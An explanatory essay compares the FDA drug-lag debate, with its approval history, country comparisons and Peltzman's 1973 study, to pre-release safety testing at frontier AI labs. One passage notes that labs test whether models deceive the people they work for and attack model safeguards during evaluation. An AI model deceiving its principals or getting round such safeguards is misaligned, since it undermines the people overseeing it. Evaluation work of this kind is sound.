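# What the drug lag controversy teaches about safety caution at frontier AI labs

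## How medicines are approved and how AI models are released

Drug lag is the time by which a medicine reaches patients later than it could have. Researchers usually measure it by comparing one country with another. Since the early 1970s, economists and physicians have argued over whether the safety review of medicines in the United States causes more deaths through delay than it prevents by keeping harmful drugs off the market. The argument has recently been extended to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs have to decide how long to test each new model before releasing it, and they worry that a slower lab will fall behind its rivals. Whether they can learn anything from the history of medicines depends partly on how similar drug approval is to the release of an AI model.

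### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound on cells and animals. Before testing it on people, the company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application includes the animal results, toxicity data, manufacturing details and a plan for each proposed study. FDA staff have 30 days to review it. They rarely delay or stop trials, but they can if, for instance, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk.

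Testing in humans then runs through three phases, for which the FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how to design the large trials | About 33% |
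| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and what rarer or slower harms it does | 25 to 30% |

Multiply the three rates together and only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials come out at the far end.

For decades the FDA expected two large controlled trials in the last phase of testing, to guard against lucky results. If a useless drug has a one-in-forty chance of looking good in any single trial, its chance of looking good in two independent trials is one in 1,600. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then a senior deputy, announced that one such trial would generally be enough, according to BioPharma Dive. The change was modest, because Congress had permitted approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997 (*The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column in Clinical Supply Leader).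 Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that new approvals had most often rested on one study since 2017. Kaplan thinks this may get treatments to patients sooner, but worries about the strength of the evidence.

If the trials go well, the company files a new drug application, which must report every study it has done, including those on animals. The FDA's *Step 4* describes the review. The review team first checks that the application is complete, and if it is, has six to ten months to reach a decision. A physician and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and inspectors visit the trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld results. In difficult cases the agency may ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The team then makes a recommendation and a senior FDA official decides. If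 the FDA asks for further studies, the company has to choose whether to carry on.

Review time, which runs from application to decision, is the short part of the approval process. By the FDA's figures, the three phases of trials take between two and seven years in total. Critics also blame the FDA for much of that time, since companies run the trials in their current form largely because the agency will ask for the results.

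The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after they go on sale because trials can miss rare side effects. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. Manufacturers have to report the harms they learn of, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily through a system called MedWatch. Meadows (2006) explains in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, an article for the FDA's magazine, that the agency usually responds to an important new risk by changing the drug's label and warning the public. Sometimes it restricts the drug's use, and in rare cases the drug leaves the market.

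### What the laws of 1938 and 1962 required

Little of this existed a century ago. The first federal drug law, of 1906, prohibited adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but manufacturers did not have to show the government anything before selling a medicine. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. By Meadows' count it killed 107 people, many of them children.

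Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article on the drug dispute, describes human testing in those years as practically unsupervised.

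Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Companies already had to prove that a drug was safe, and now they also needed "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that it did what they claimed. The amendments also reversed the default, so that a drug stayed off the market until the FDA actively approved it. The agency had 180 days to decide, or longer if the review required it. The FDA also began to supervise human trials more closely, and participants had to give informed consent, with some exceptions.

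Whether a drug is safe enough to use depends partly on whether it works, though critics of the 1962 law often treat the two questions as separate. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, objects that thalidomide's problem was safety, so the disaster gave Congress no reason to demand proof that drugs work. Seidman quotes a former FDA commissioner, George Larrick, who told Congress in 1964 that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have forced the agency to take insulin off the market. Insulin can kill, but it is worth taking because untreated diabetes is more likely to, and nobody can make that judgement without knowing whether the drug works. A useless medicine also does harm if a patient takes it in place of a good one. When the FDA reviewed the new drugs it had allowed on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective.

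The drawback was a much heavier burden of proof. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its application for a contraceptive in 1962 ran to 12,370 pages, and one for an anaesthetic in 1968 to slightly more than 72,000. These were different drugs, and page counts are a crude measure. Congress also passed the amendments only in October 1962, so they can hardly explain all of the increase by that year. Still, both sides of the dispute agree that bringing a drug to market became slower and more expensive.

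### How a frontier model reaches its users

To build a frontier model, a lab first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text, code and images, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. It then trains the network further to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. A US lab does not need permission at either stage comparable to what a drug company needs before its first human trial.

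The next step is pre-release evaluation. Testers, most of them the lab's own staff or contractors, test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also examine how it behaves, including whether it deceives the people it works for, and attack its safeguards to see whether they hold. The lab compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which test results require particular safeguards or a halt. If its managers are satisfied, they release the model, usually with a document describing the tests. By then the lab's employees have often been using the model for some time.

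Release is also less final for an AI model than for a pill. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off for everyone within hours. It can no longer do this once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can then keep a copy.

The main difference between this path and the FDA's is that the company that profits from releasing a model ordinarily also decides whether to release it. The company wrote the safety framework, ran most of the tests, and judges whether the model has passed. The government can also ask to test a model, but the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 made such review voluntary. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

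Drug companies, like AI labs, test their own products. They design, pay for and run the trials, and the FDA gives them wide latitude in how they do it. The difference is that officials with no share in the profits then read the data, visit the trial sites and can refuse approval. In this respect, a US frontier model in 2026 is more like a medicine before 1938 than one today.

Labs do not always release models as soon as they can. They worry about their reputations and about lawsuits, and some of their staff take the dangers very seriously. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that its model Mythos could quickly discover and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. The company withheld the model from general release and gave it only to a handful of partner companies, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. But the decision was Anthropic's,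 and a lab that had less money or saw the risk differently could have decided otherwise.

### The charge and the reply

Critics of the drug lag believe that people die waiting for good medicines that are still in trials or under review, and that these losses exceed the harm that the review prevents. Bate (2023), in *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process*, calls it "possible, perhaps even probable" that the lag since 1962 has caused more deaths than the FDA's added caution has prevented.

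Defenders of the FDA reply that the wait is the time it takes to find out whether a drug works and whom it hurts. If it were sold sooner, they argue, doctors would be prescribing it before anyone knew it was good. FDA officials answered the charge before a Senate subcommittee in 1973, testifying that Americans were not missing any significant drug of adequately proven safety and effectiveness, and that the benefits of the system far outweighed its risks.

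As Seidman saw, it is close to a tautology to testify that Americans have every proven drug, because the FDA regards a drug as proven when the evidence meets the FDA's own standard. The critics dispute that standard, but they disagree about what should replace it. Sam Peltzman, a University of Chicago economist, concluded that Congress should repeal the 1962 amendments. The pharmacologist William Wardell would have kept the regulator, but wanted it to rely less on a single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring drugs after release. Other critics have the opposite concern. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that the pressure on the FDA came overwhelmingly from industry, which would tend to produce too many approvals.

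### Why the comparison came up in 2026

People who study AI policy had been looking to the FDA for lessons for some years. The AI Now Institute has examined the agency's history for what it can teach about overseeing AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London published a similar report, *Safe before Sale*, in 2023. The idea reached the White House in May 2026, amid the alarm over Mythos. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in a television interview that the administration was studying an order on future models that might create vulnerabilities. They would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

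Hassett's words, taken literally, describe the 1938 law, which required drugs to be safe but not effective. Even that law did not require drugs to be free of danger. As Seidman observes, an absolute standard of safety would keep every drug off the market, including aspirin. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a stated use in a particular group of patients. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and it is far from clear what a lab would have to submit to show that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

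A worry like the one about drug lag followed within weeks. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quoted one observer who thought testing the most capable models before release was reasonable but saw "a potential very large cost to innovation and speed of development" if the government took too long. By July the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). That left the labs to decide how much caution was too much.

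Half a century of research on medicines bears directly on whether safety review mainly delays good products or mainly prevents harm. Whether the answer also holds for an AI lab that fears its rivals is a separate question, though people tend to confuse the two. Drug companies also compete, but the FDA's rules bind every company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States, so a firm that spends four years on its last phase of trials does not lose American patients to a competitor that skipped them. A lab that decides on its own to hold back a finished model has no such protection. Someone could therefore reject the drug lag charge entirely, believe that the FDA's caution has saved a great many lives, and still doubt that a single lab does any good by waiting while the others release.

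## Drug lag: what it means and what comparisons between countries show

A medicine can be late in two senses. It can reach patients in one country later than in another, which anyone can check by comparing the two dates. It can also reach patients later than it would have under better rules, which is harder to check because the earlier date is hypothetical. When critics of the FDA talk about lives lost, they usually mean the second kind of delay, but most of their evidence comes from comparing countries.

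### The parts of the delay

The lag between two countries is the sum of several delays. If a drug goes on sale in Britain before the United States, the American lag is

*extra trial time + extra delay before the company applies + extra review time + extra time between approval and sale*

where "extra" means the American figure minus the British one. Any of the four can be negative.

Companies often submit the same trial results to several regulators, so the time spent on trials adds nothing to the lag between those countries, whether the trials took two years or ten. If every rich country required ten years of trials, none would lag behind the others because of the trials, but patients in all of them would have to wait for new drugs. Comparisons between countries therefore cannot measure the delay caused by requirements that all regulators share.

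The time between approval and sale is easy to overlook. *An international comparative analysis of public reimbursement of orphan drugs* found that, for a group of rare-disease drugs, a median of 14.8 months passed between approval in Canada and an agreement on price. Canadians who relied on public insurance could wait longer for that agreement than for the regulator's decision.

Some drugs never arrive, so researchers who average the lag over drugs sold in both countries leave them out. Yet patients who never get a useful drug lose more than patients who wait two years for it.

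### Britain and the United States after 1962

Much of the case against the FDA goes back to *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973), which compared when new drugs reached the two countries between 1962 and 1971. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) updated the study and considered what the differences meant for patients. Britain regulated drugs more lightly at the time. Until September 1971, British companies submitted their drugs for safety review voluntarily, though virtually all did so. The reviewers gave some weight to whether a drug worked, but left most of that judgement to doctors.

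The study covered 180 new drugs in nine areas of treatment. By the end of 1971, 82 of them were on sale in both countries. Britain had 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 came out in both countries in the same year. The remaining 98 drugs were on sale in only one country, 77 in Britain and 21 in the United States.

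Across the 82 drugs that reached both countries, Britain was ahead by an average of about nine months, after subtracting the American leads from the British ones. This net lag is shorter than the 2.8-year figure. The larger gap was in the 77 drugs that Americans could not get at all. It is hard to know how much patients lost by not having them, because some were new kinds of medicine and others belonged to drug families that American doctors already had.

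Britain was furthest ahead of the United States in drugs for the heart and blood pressure, diuretics, and drugs for breathing, infections and the stomach. According to a 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive, the FDA's doors were "essentially closed" to heart and blood pressure drugs for a decade. But the two countries had about the same number of cancer drugs that were unavailable in the other, and none of these was outstandingly good or bad. Some individual delays were long. Cromolyn sodium, which helps to prevent asthma attacks, reached the United States five and a half years after Britain, and by then 55 countries had it. Fifty countries had rifampin, one of the least toxic of the effective tuberculosis drugs, before the United States did.

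Launch dates can understate the lag, because the FDA may at first approve a drug for only some of its uses. The heart drug propranolol went on sale in the United States three years later than in Britain, but at first only for relatively minor uses. The FDA did not approve it for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, until 1973, and by 1975 had still not approved it for high blood pressure. Approval dates can also overstate the lag, since doctors may prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has not approved. They had used lidocaine for irregular heartbeats for some years before the agency approved that use in 1971.

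To find out whether the missing drugs mattered, Wardell surveyed specialists at British teaching hospitals. They estimated that two-thirds of the angina patients taking beta-blockers, the class of drugs that includes propranolol, would have worse control of their angina without them. The specialists had chosen to prescribe these drugs, so they were not neutral, and Wardell and Lasagna acknowledge that the answers were subjective. In a second survey, doctors in Rochester, New York, had heard of an average of only 1.6 of twelve drugs that were new or unavailable in the United States, so few of them could have complained about what they were missing.

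The book's best-known estimate of harm concerns sleeping pills. Barbiturates can easily kill in overdose, and Britain had approved a much safer sleeping pill, nitrazepam. For five years, Britain had approved a pill of this type and the United States had not. Wardell and Lasagna calculated from two years of poisoning records that sedatives and sleeping pills accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans over that period. They thought a third of these deaths, or about 1,200, were preventable, based on how widely New Zealanders used nitrazepam. An encyclopedia article on Econlib, an economics website, attributes all 3,700 deaths to the lack of nitrazepam.

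Even 1,200 is probably too high an estimate of the deaths that earlier approval alone would have prevented, although the poisoning records missed many deaths. The estimate assumes that someone would have promoted the safer pill vigorously and that officials would have endorsed it. American doctors could already prescribe close relatives of nitrazepam, such as Valium, but the FDA had not approved them as sleeping pills.

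Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious than Britain. This was an informed judgement by two pharmacologists who knew the drugs well. They had good evidence that particular drugs had helped British patients, but they could not weigh the total benefit against the harm because, as they point out, nobody had a method for measuring the benefit of drugs to a whole population.

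It is also unclear how much of the gap the FDA caused. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) cites a study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The study found that approval took 6 to 18 months less in four out of five foreign countries. That difference is a substantial part of the lag but not all of it. The rest could come from companies applying later in the United States, perhaps because the FDA wanted more trials.

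The gap narrowed between 1972 and 1974, when the FDA was trying to modernise its reviews and Britain's were becoming more bureaucratic. Britain's lead in drugs for infections disappeared. But the narrowing was either temporary or small. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found an average American lag of 1.9 years in both 1978 to 1982 and 1983 to 1987. Respiratory drugs were still 5.1 years behind.

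### How the United States moved ahead

By the 2000s, after a 1992 law had given the FDA fees from drug companies and deadlines for its reviews, the order had reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues at Yale examined the drugs that the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada approved between 2001 and 2010. According to Pharmacy Times, the regulators approved 289 different drugs, including 72 that all three approved. The median review of those 72 took 268 days at the FDA, 356 at the EMA and 366 at Health Canada. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reported that American patients got 64% of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe first, and 86% of those approved in both the United States and Canada.

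The FDA was faster even though it sent more applications back. It approved 62% of applications in the first round of review, compared with 96% at the EMA, according to RAPS (2012), which cited an exchange with the researchers. Extra rounds should have made the FDA look slower, and it did have some of the slowest reviews, including a few that lasted nearly four years.

Downing and colleagues repeated the comparison with Europe for 2011 to 2015. The median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the EMA, or 303 and 369 days for the 142 drugs that both had approved, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Turning the Tables* (2017). NovaMedica (2017) noted that the FDA was faster particularly with drugs for cancer and blood diseases.

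These figures cover review time only. In *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, Papanicolas, Wouters, Sawaya and colleagues (2026) separated review time from the company's delay in applying, which they measured from its first application anywhere. The study covers the 241 new drugs that the FDA or the EMA approved between 2014 and 2018 and tracks them at five regulators until the end of 2022.

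| Regulator | Share of the 241 drugs it reviewed | Median delay before application (months) | Median review time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 0 | 9.6 |
| European Union | 85% | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| Canada | 71% | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Japan | 49% | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Australia | 63% | 18.5 | 11.6 |

In Canada, Japan and Australia, drugs were approved later than in the United States mostly because companies applied later. Australia's regulator took only two months longer than the FDA to review a drug, but the typical company applied there a year and a half after its first application elsewhere. That application delay is a rough figure because nearly half of the Australian application dates were missing. In Europe, by contrast, companies applied almost as soon as in the United States, and most of the lag came from a review that took four and a half months longer.

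The European pattern is even stronger for cancer drugs. For 89 treatments approved between 2010 and 2019, *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that the FDA received applications a median of 20 days before the EMA did. The median review then took 200 days in the United States and 426 in Europe, including about two months for the European Commission to adopt the EMA's recommendation. Faster European review would therefore have made these drugs available earlier.

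Japan's regulator was the fastest of the major agencies from 2014 to 2016, according to figures from a regulatory research centre reported by RAPS. Yet among 285 drugs that both Japan and the United States approved between 2014 and 2022, US approval came a median of 1.3 years and a mean of 2.8 years earlier, according to the IQVIA Institute, part of a health data company. The mean is much higher because Japan approved some drugs many years later.

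Money is the most likely reason companies go to the United States first. They can set their own launch prices there, whereas the other four systems assess a new drug's added benefit and use that assessment to negotiate prices. Papanicolas and colleagues found shorter delays where markets were larger and launch prices higher. These are correlations, but they are consistent with companies wanting to earn back their costs.

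Drug companies now make the same complaint about Europe that American critics used to make about the United States. Germany's drug industry association commissioned Charles River Associates to measure a "widening innovation gap" between Europe and its competitors, particularly the United States and China.

### Drugs that never arrive

Japanese researchers call it "drug loss" when a medicine approved abroad is never developed for Japan. In March 2023, 86 drugs approved in both the United States and the European Union had not entered development in Japan, according to *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products*. Of these, 72 came from young companies or were for rare diseases or children.

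Drug loss can make drug lag look shorter than it is. For children's cancer drugs, *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* found that Japan's median lag behind the United States fell from 48.9 months before 2017 to 21.1 months afterwards. But these medians include only drugs that Japan has approved. The later one leaves out some slow drugs because they haven't had time to be approved yet. Approvals also levelled off about two years after the American date, with a substantial share of the drugs still unapproved, so others may never arrive.

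Canada has a similar problem with drugs for rare diseases. Between 1999 and 2022 the FDA approved 326 of them, and Health Canada approved 70.9% of these for the same use, according to *Orphan Drug Approval in Canada, 1999-2022*. The share fell from 83.3% in the earliest years to 60.0% in the latest, though Health Canada may still approve a few of the recent drugs.

Outright refusal explains few of the drugs missing from Canada. *New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) reports that Health Canada considered 272 new drugs between December 2015 and December 2022 and approved 257. Most of the missing drugs are unavailable because no company applied for approval. Companies may not apply if they expect a refusal, though, so the regulator could still be partly responsible.

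How much patients lose depends on which drugs are unavailable. Papanicolas and colleagues used ratings by Canadian, French and German authorities to judge how much each drug improved on existing treatment. Companies submitted 87% of the high-value drugs to the Australian regulator, but only 54% of the low-value ones. About three-quarters of all the drugs were low-value, so a simple count of missing drugs exaggerates the loss. The count of 77 drugs that Americans lacked in 1971 may exaggerate their loss for the same reason.

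### Whether the slower country was safer

If American caution worked, the United States should have had fewer dangerous drugs on its market than Britain. Wardell and Lasagna looked for drugs sold only in Britain that later had safety problems there. They found three, and thought these did little damage compared with the everyday harm from old, familiar drugs. In one study of hospital patients, drugs in use for more than thirty years caused over half of the bad reactions.

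Later researchers counted safety withdrawals, an imperfect measure of harm because the number depends partly on how readily a country withdraws drugs. *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna, 1984) listed the drugs that left either market between 1964 and 1983 while their safety was in question. Of the drugs introduced in those two decades, eight were discontinued in Britain and five in the United States. Of those introduced after 1974, three were discontinued in Britain and four in the United States. Overall, only about 2% of new drugs left the market this way.

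Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, found a much bigger difference, with Britain withdrawing more than twice as many new prescription drugs on safety grounds as the United States between 1971 and 1992. BioWorld reported that industry representatives had long responded to such counts by saying that Britain also approved more drugs and that the percentages withdrawn were comparable.

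The number of drugs withdrawn and the percentage withdrawn measure different things. Suppose a strict country approves 100 drugs and withdraws two, while a lenient one approves 200 and withdraws four. Patients in the lenient country get two more drugs that turn out to be dangerous and 98 more that don't. Equal percentages would suggest that the strict regulator was no better at telling safe drugs from dangerous ones and just let fewer of both through. But Bakke and colleagues had only three or four withdrawals on each side for the later drugs, so one more would have changed the result.

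Besides counting withdrawals, Abraham and Davis interviewed regulators and industry scientists and used regulatory records that only governments and companies had seen. They considered whether Britain withdrew more drugs than the United States because it approved more, because companies took riskier drugs there first, or because its regulators were better at detecting problems after release. They also asked whether the slower American regulators had learned from harm in Britain and Europe. Their main explanation was that stricter American review had kept unsafe drugs out.

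The strongest support for this comes from anti-inflammatory drugs. In a separate article, Abraham and Davis examined products that the United States had refused on safety grounds and that Britain had approved but later withdrawn for similar reasons. Neither luck nor the number of approvals easily explains this. Still, these are cases in which the FDA turned out to be right. A full comparison would also include drugs that the FDA kept out but that served British patients well.

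Learning from other countries probably mattered too, even if it was not the main reason. When the FDA warned in 1966 and 1969 that contraceptive pills could cause blood clots, it relied entirely on British and Scandinavian studies. American monitoring was weak. In 1971 the United States sent the World Health Organization a quarter as many reports of bad reactions as Canada did. American patients were benefiting from evidence from patients in other countries, some of whom had been harmed.

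This makes it harder to credit the FDA with the difference. Gieringer used the gap between foreign and American casualties to estimate roughly how much harm the FDA's stricter rules had prevented. But Americans avoided some of that harm simply because other countries used the drugs first, and not every country can wait for others to do so. Waiting also did not always protect Americans. The FDA approved the arthritis drug Oraflex partly on foreign data, and by the time the drug left the market in 1982, it had 61 British and 11 American victims.

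The difference between the countries later shrank. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020) found a dramatic increase in American withdrawals in 1993 to 2004, compared with 1971 to 1992, and attributed it to a more permissive culture at the FDA. The US also became more likely to keep a drug on sale after Britain had withdrawn it. However, a research centre at Tufts University found no sign that drugs with longer American reviews had been safer. Drugs withdrawn since 1980 had taken an average of 2.14 years to approve, against 2.08 for all drugs, according to Reuters Events' *Study finds no link between drug safety and US approval speed*. This is a weak test, because if reviewers spend longer on drugs that worry them, the riskiest drugs will have long reviews even when the extra time does some good.

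Drugs often arrived late in Japan, but a low number of withdrawals there would not show that Japanese patients had been safer. Japan's regulators rarely withdraw a drug and prefer to strengthen the warnings or narrow the approved uses, according to *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals*.

### Comparing a fast AI lab with a slow one

Suppose someone compared the number of harmful incidents after release for two frontier labs, one that tests its models for two weeks and one that tests for three months. This comparison would have most of the same problems as the drug comparisons, and some would be worse.

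Wardell could compare when the same drug was introduced in two countries, but two AI labs release different models, so they have no common product to compare. The slower lab may also be slower because its model is more capable and its test results are more worrying. It could then have more incidents than its rival even if the extra testing had prevented many, which is the same problem as in the Tufts figures.

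Release dates also don't show why a model was delayed. A lab might hold back a finished model because it is short of chips, the model costs too much to run, or it wants to launch after a competitor. Counting all of that time as caution would repeat the mistake of blaming Australia's regulator for the eighteen months before a company applied. Outsiders would need to know when the model was finished, when each test ended, and why the lab waited to avoid this mistake. Price controls would be less of a problem because labs set their own prices. Differences in size would matter a good deal because a lab with ten times as many users will probably see more incidents even if its model is equally safe.

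The advantage of going second would distort the comparison most. A lab that releases three months after its rival can see how people misuse the rival's model and get around its safeguards, then fix the same weaknesses in its own model. Its cleaner record would be partly due to the rival's earlier release. If both labs waited three months, neither would have the other's users to learn from.

The history of medicines offers no guide to one difference between drugs and AI models. In 1970, a pill taken in London could not poison someone in America, so British and American casualties could be counted separately. But people who use one lab's model to break into computers can attack another lab's customers as easily as anyone else. A slower lab could therefore have almost no incidents involving its own models while the public it meant to protect was no safer.

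## Forgone benefit: counting what is lost while a product waits

The length of a lag is a poor guide to how much patients lost. A two-year wait for the first good treatment of a common disease may cost thousands of lives, while the same wait for the fifth pill in a crowded family of drugs may cost none. To count the loss, economists estimate the forgone benefit, the good that a product would have done during the time it was unavailable:

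*forgone benefit = delay × users per year × gain per user over the best available alternative*

Suppose a new heart drug arrives two years late, and 100,000 patients a year would have taken it. Without treatment 5% of them die within a year, and with the drug 3% do. The drug saves 0.02 lives per patient, so the delay causes 2 × 100,000 × 0.02 = 4,000 deaths. If doctors already have an older drug that lowers the death rate to 3.5%, the new one saves only 0.005 more lives per patient, and the delay causes 1,000 deaths. Often the older drug helps only some patients. If half of them cannot tolerate it, the delay causes 2,500 deaths. If the older drug works as well as the new one for every patient, the delay causes no deaths. An AI model that a lab holds back usually has substitutes too, such as the lab's previous model or a rival's.

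An estimate of forgone benefit should use the number of people who take the drug once it is well established, even though few take it in its first year on sale. A two-year delay pushes the whole growth in use back by two years, so patients eventually lose two years of full use.

Researchers also have to decide when the delay begins. *Life Years Lost Due to Regulatory and Reimbursement Delays* applied the formula to new cancer drugs in England, Scotland and France, and counted the delay from when there was evidence that a drug worked. For seven drugs in England, approval came an average of 237 days later, and patients lost about 25,000 years of life because of that delay. A decision on public funding took a further 537 days, which led to the loss of about 21,500 more years. These results are preliminary. The longer delay probably led to a smaller loss because the average number of days gives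 every drug equal weight, however many patients need it.

The formula works best for a drug now known to be good. A rule that released drugs earlier would also release some useless or harmful ones, for which the gain per user is zero or negative. Judging the rule means averaging the gain over all the drugs it would release.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

The formula requires a list of delayed drugs, which cannot include drugs that companies never developed because testing had become too expensive. Sam Peltzman's 1973 study tried to measure the losses from both delayed and undeveloped drugs by comparing the whole market for new drugs before and after the 1962 amendments.

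Peltzman first estimated how many drugs the law had prevented, using a statistical model based on the years 1948 to 1962. According to Marotta On Money's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, which is highly critical of the agency, the most important of the model's three variables was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier. A large market encourages research, and a new drug took about two years to develop at the time. The model predicted 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year after 1962, but the actual average was 16. Fifteen years of data is very little for such a model, but the average before 1962 was about 40, so simply comparing the averages before and after the law gives nearly the same result.

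Losing 25 drugs a year would not matter if all of them were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if manufacturers had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors found that it did not work. He estimated demand from prices and market shares, shortly after a drug's introduction and again four years later, and found little difference. So there seemed to have been little spending on useless drugs for the law to prevent. Sales of new drugs also held up no better after 1962, when the FDA was certifying that they worked.

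As a further check, Peltzman used expert ratings from the American Medical Association. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the results were mixed. Drugs the experts rated ineffective were more common before 1963, and they lost market share after their introduction, which suggests that doctors learned. But these drugs made up a somewhat larger share of sales after the law than before.

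Finally, Peltzman put a dollar value on the gains and losses using consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. A patient who would pay $10 for a medicine that costs $4 has a surplus of $6, and loses it if the medicine never appears. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that consumers gained about $100 million a year by spending less on ineffective drugs. He estimated that they lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition kept prices up.

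Reason's *Trends* (1973) puts the net loss at $250 million to $500 million a year, or 5 to 10% of what Americans spent on drugs. For consumers, the law was therefore like a tax of that size on their prescriptions.

This figure leaves out rare disasters and major breakthroughs. Peltzman estimated that two more years of testing would cost about $1 billion if they delayed a breakthrough like streptomycin, an early tuberculosis drug, and would save about $100 million if they prevented a disaster like thalidomide. Such a delay was at least as likely as such a disaster being prevented. But Peltzman thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor delayed any extraordinary advance.

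### Objections to the study

Responding at Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and argued that the number of important ones had been fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman's model had already allowed for the earlier fall by tying the number of new drugs to growth in demand, a relationship that changed after the 1962 law. Peltzman later objected that the FDA's choice of important drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a statistically significant change.

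Peltzman's figures give some support to each side. New chemical entities averaged 39 a year from 1951 to 1954, 42 in the next four years and 44 from 1959 to 1962, then dropped to 17 and 15 in the following two four-year periods. This looks much more like a sudden break than a gradual decline, although a four-year average could hide a fall that began in 1960 or 1961. Other new drugs, mostly new combinations of old ingredients, were already declining before the law, from 352 a year to 239, and then fell to 120.

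New drugs became scarcer abroad too, so the law cannot explain the whole decline. But Peltzman found that American introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones. American introductions fell by about 60% in total, so British ones fell by only about 15%. The comparison may understate the law's effect, because a drug that a company abandons because of American rules never reaches British patients either.

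Economists also debated the study, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins commented on it in the journal that had published it (*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, 1975). The study's most disputable part is the consumer surplus calculation, which works only if doctors can learn from experience that a drug is useless.

Seidman doubts that doctors can learn which drugs work. Without a large controlled trial, a doctor can rarely tell whether a patient recovered because of the drug, and most of what doctors know about a drug comes from its manufacturer. If they don't learn, demand for a useless drug stays high and Peltzman's method counts it as a good one. This may have happened often, since the FDA later judged about a third of the drugs from 1938 to 1962 ineffective. At the hearings, Peltzman argued that a drug with real scientific merit should sell better than average. Senator Gaylord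 Nelson replied that doctors often prescribed one drug that most experts thought they should hardly use.

The largest loss in the calculation also depends on the assumption that manufacturers' claims before 1962 were accurate. Demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, and Peltzman argued that this was because the law limited what manufacturers could claim, leaving doctors with less information. But if the old claims were exaggerated, lower demand was what Congress wanted.

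Peltzman made a strong case that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs. His estimate that consumers' losses were equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases is much less certain, because it also depends on what the missing drugs were worth. An economist on the staff of a government review panel concluded that the evidence did not allow firm judgements about the law's overall effect on consumers.

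Companies may be abandoning more drugs today than they did then, because drugs now cost more to develop. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* reports that the cost of developing an approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. But the 1962 drug law is unlikely to be the only reason costs were still rising fifty years later.

### Beta-blockers

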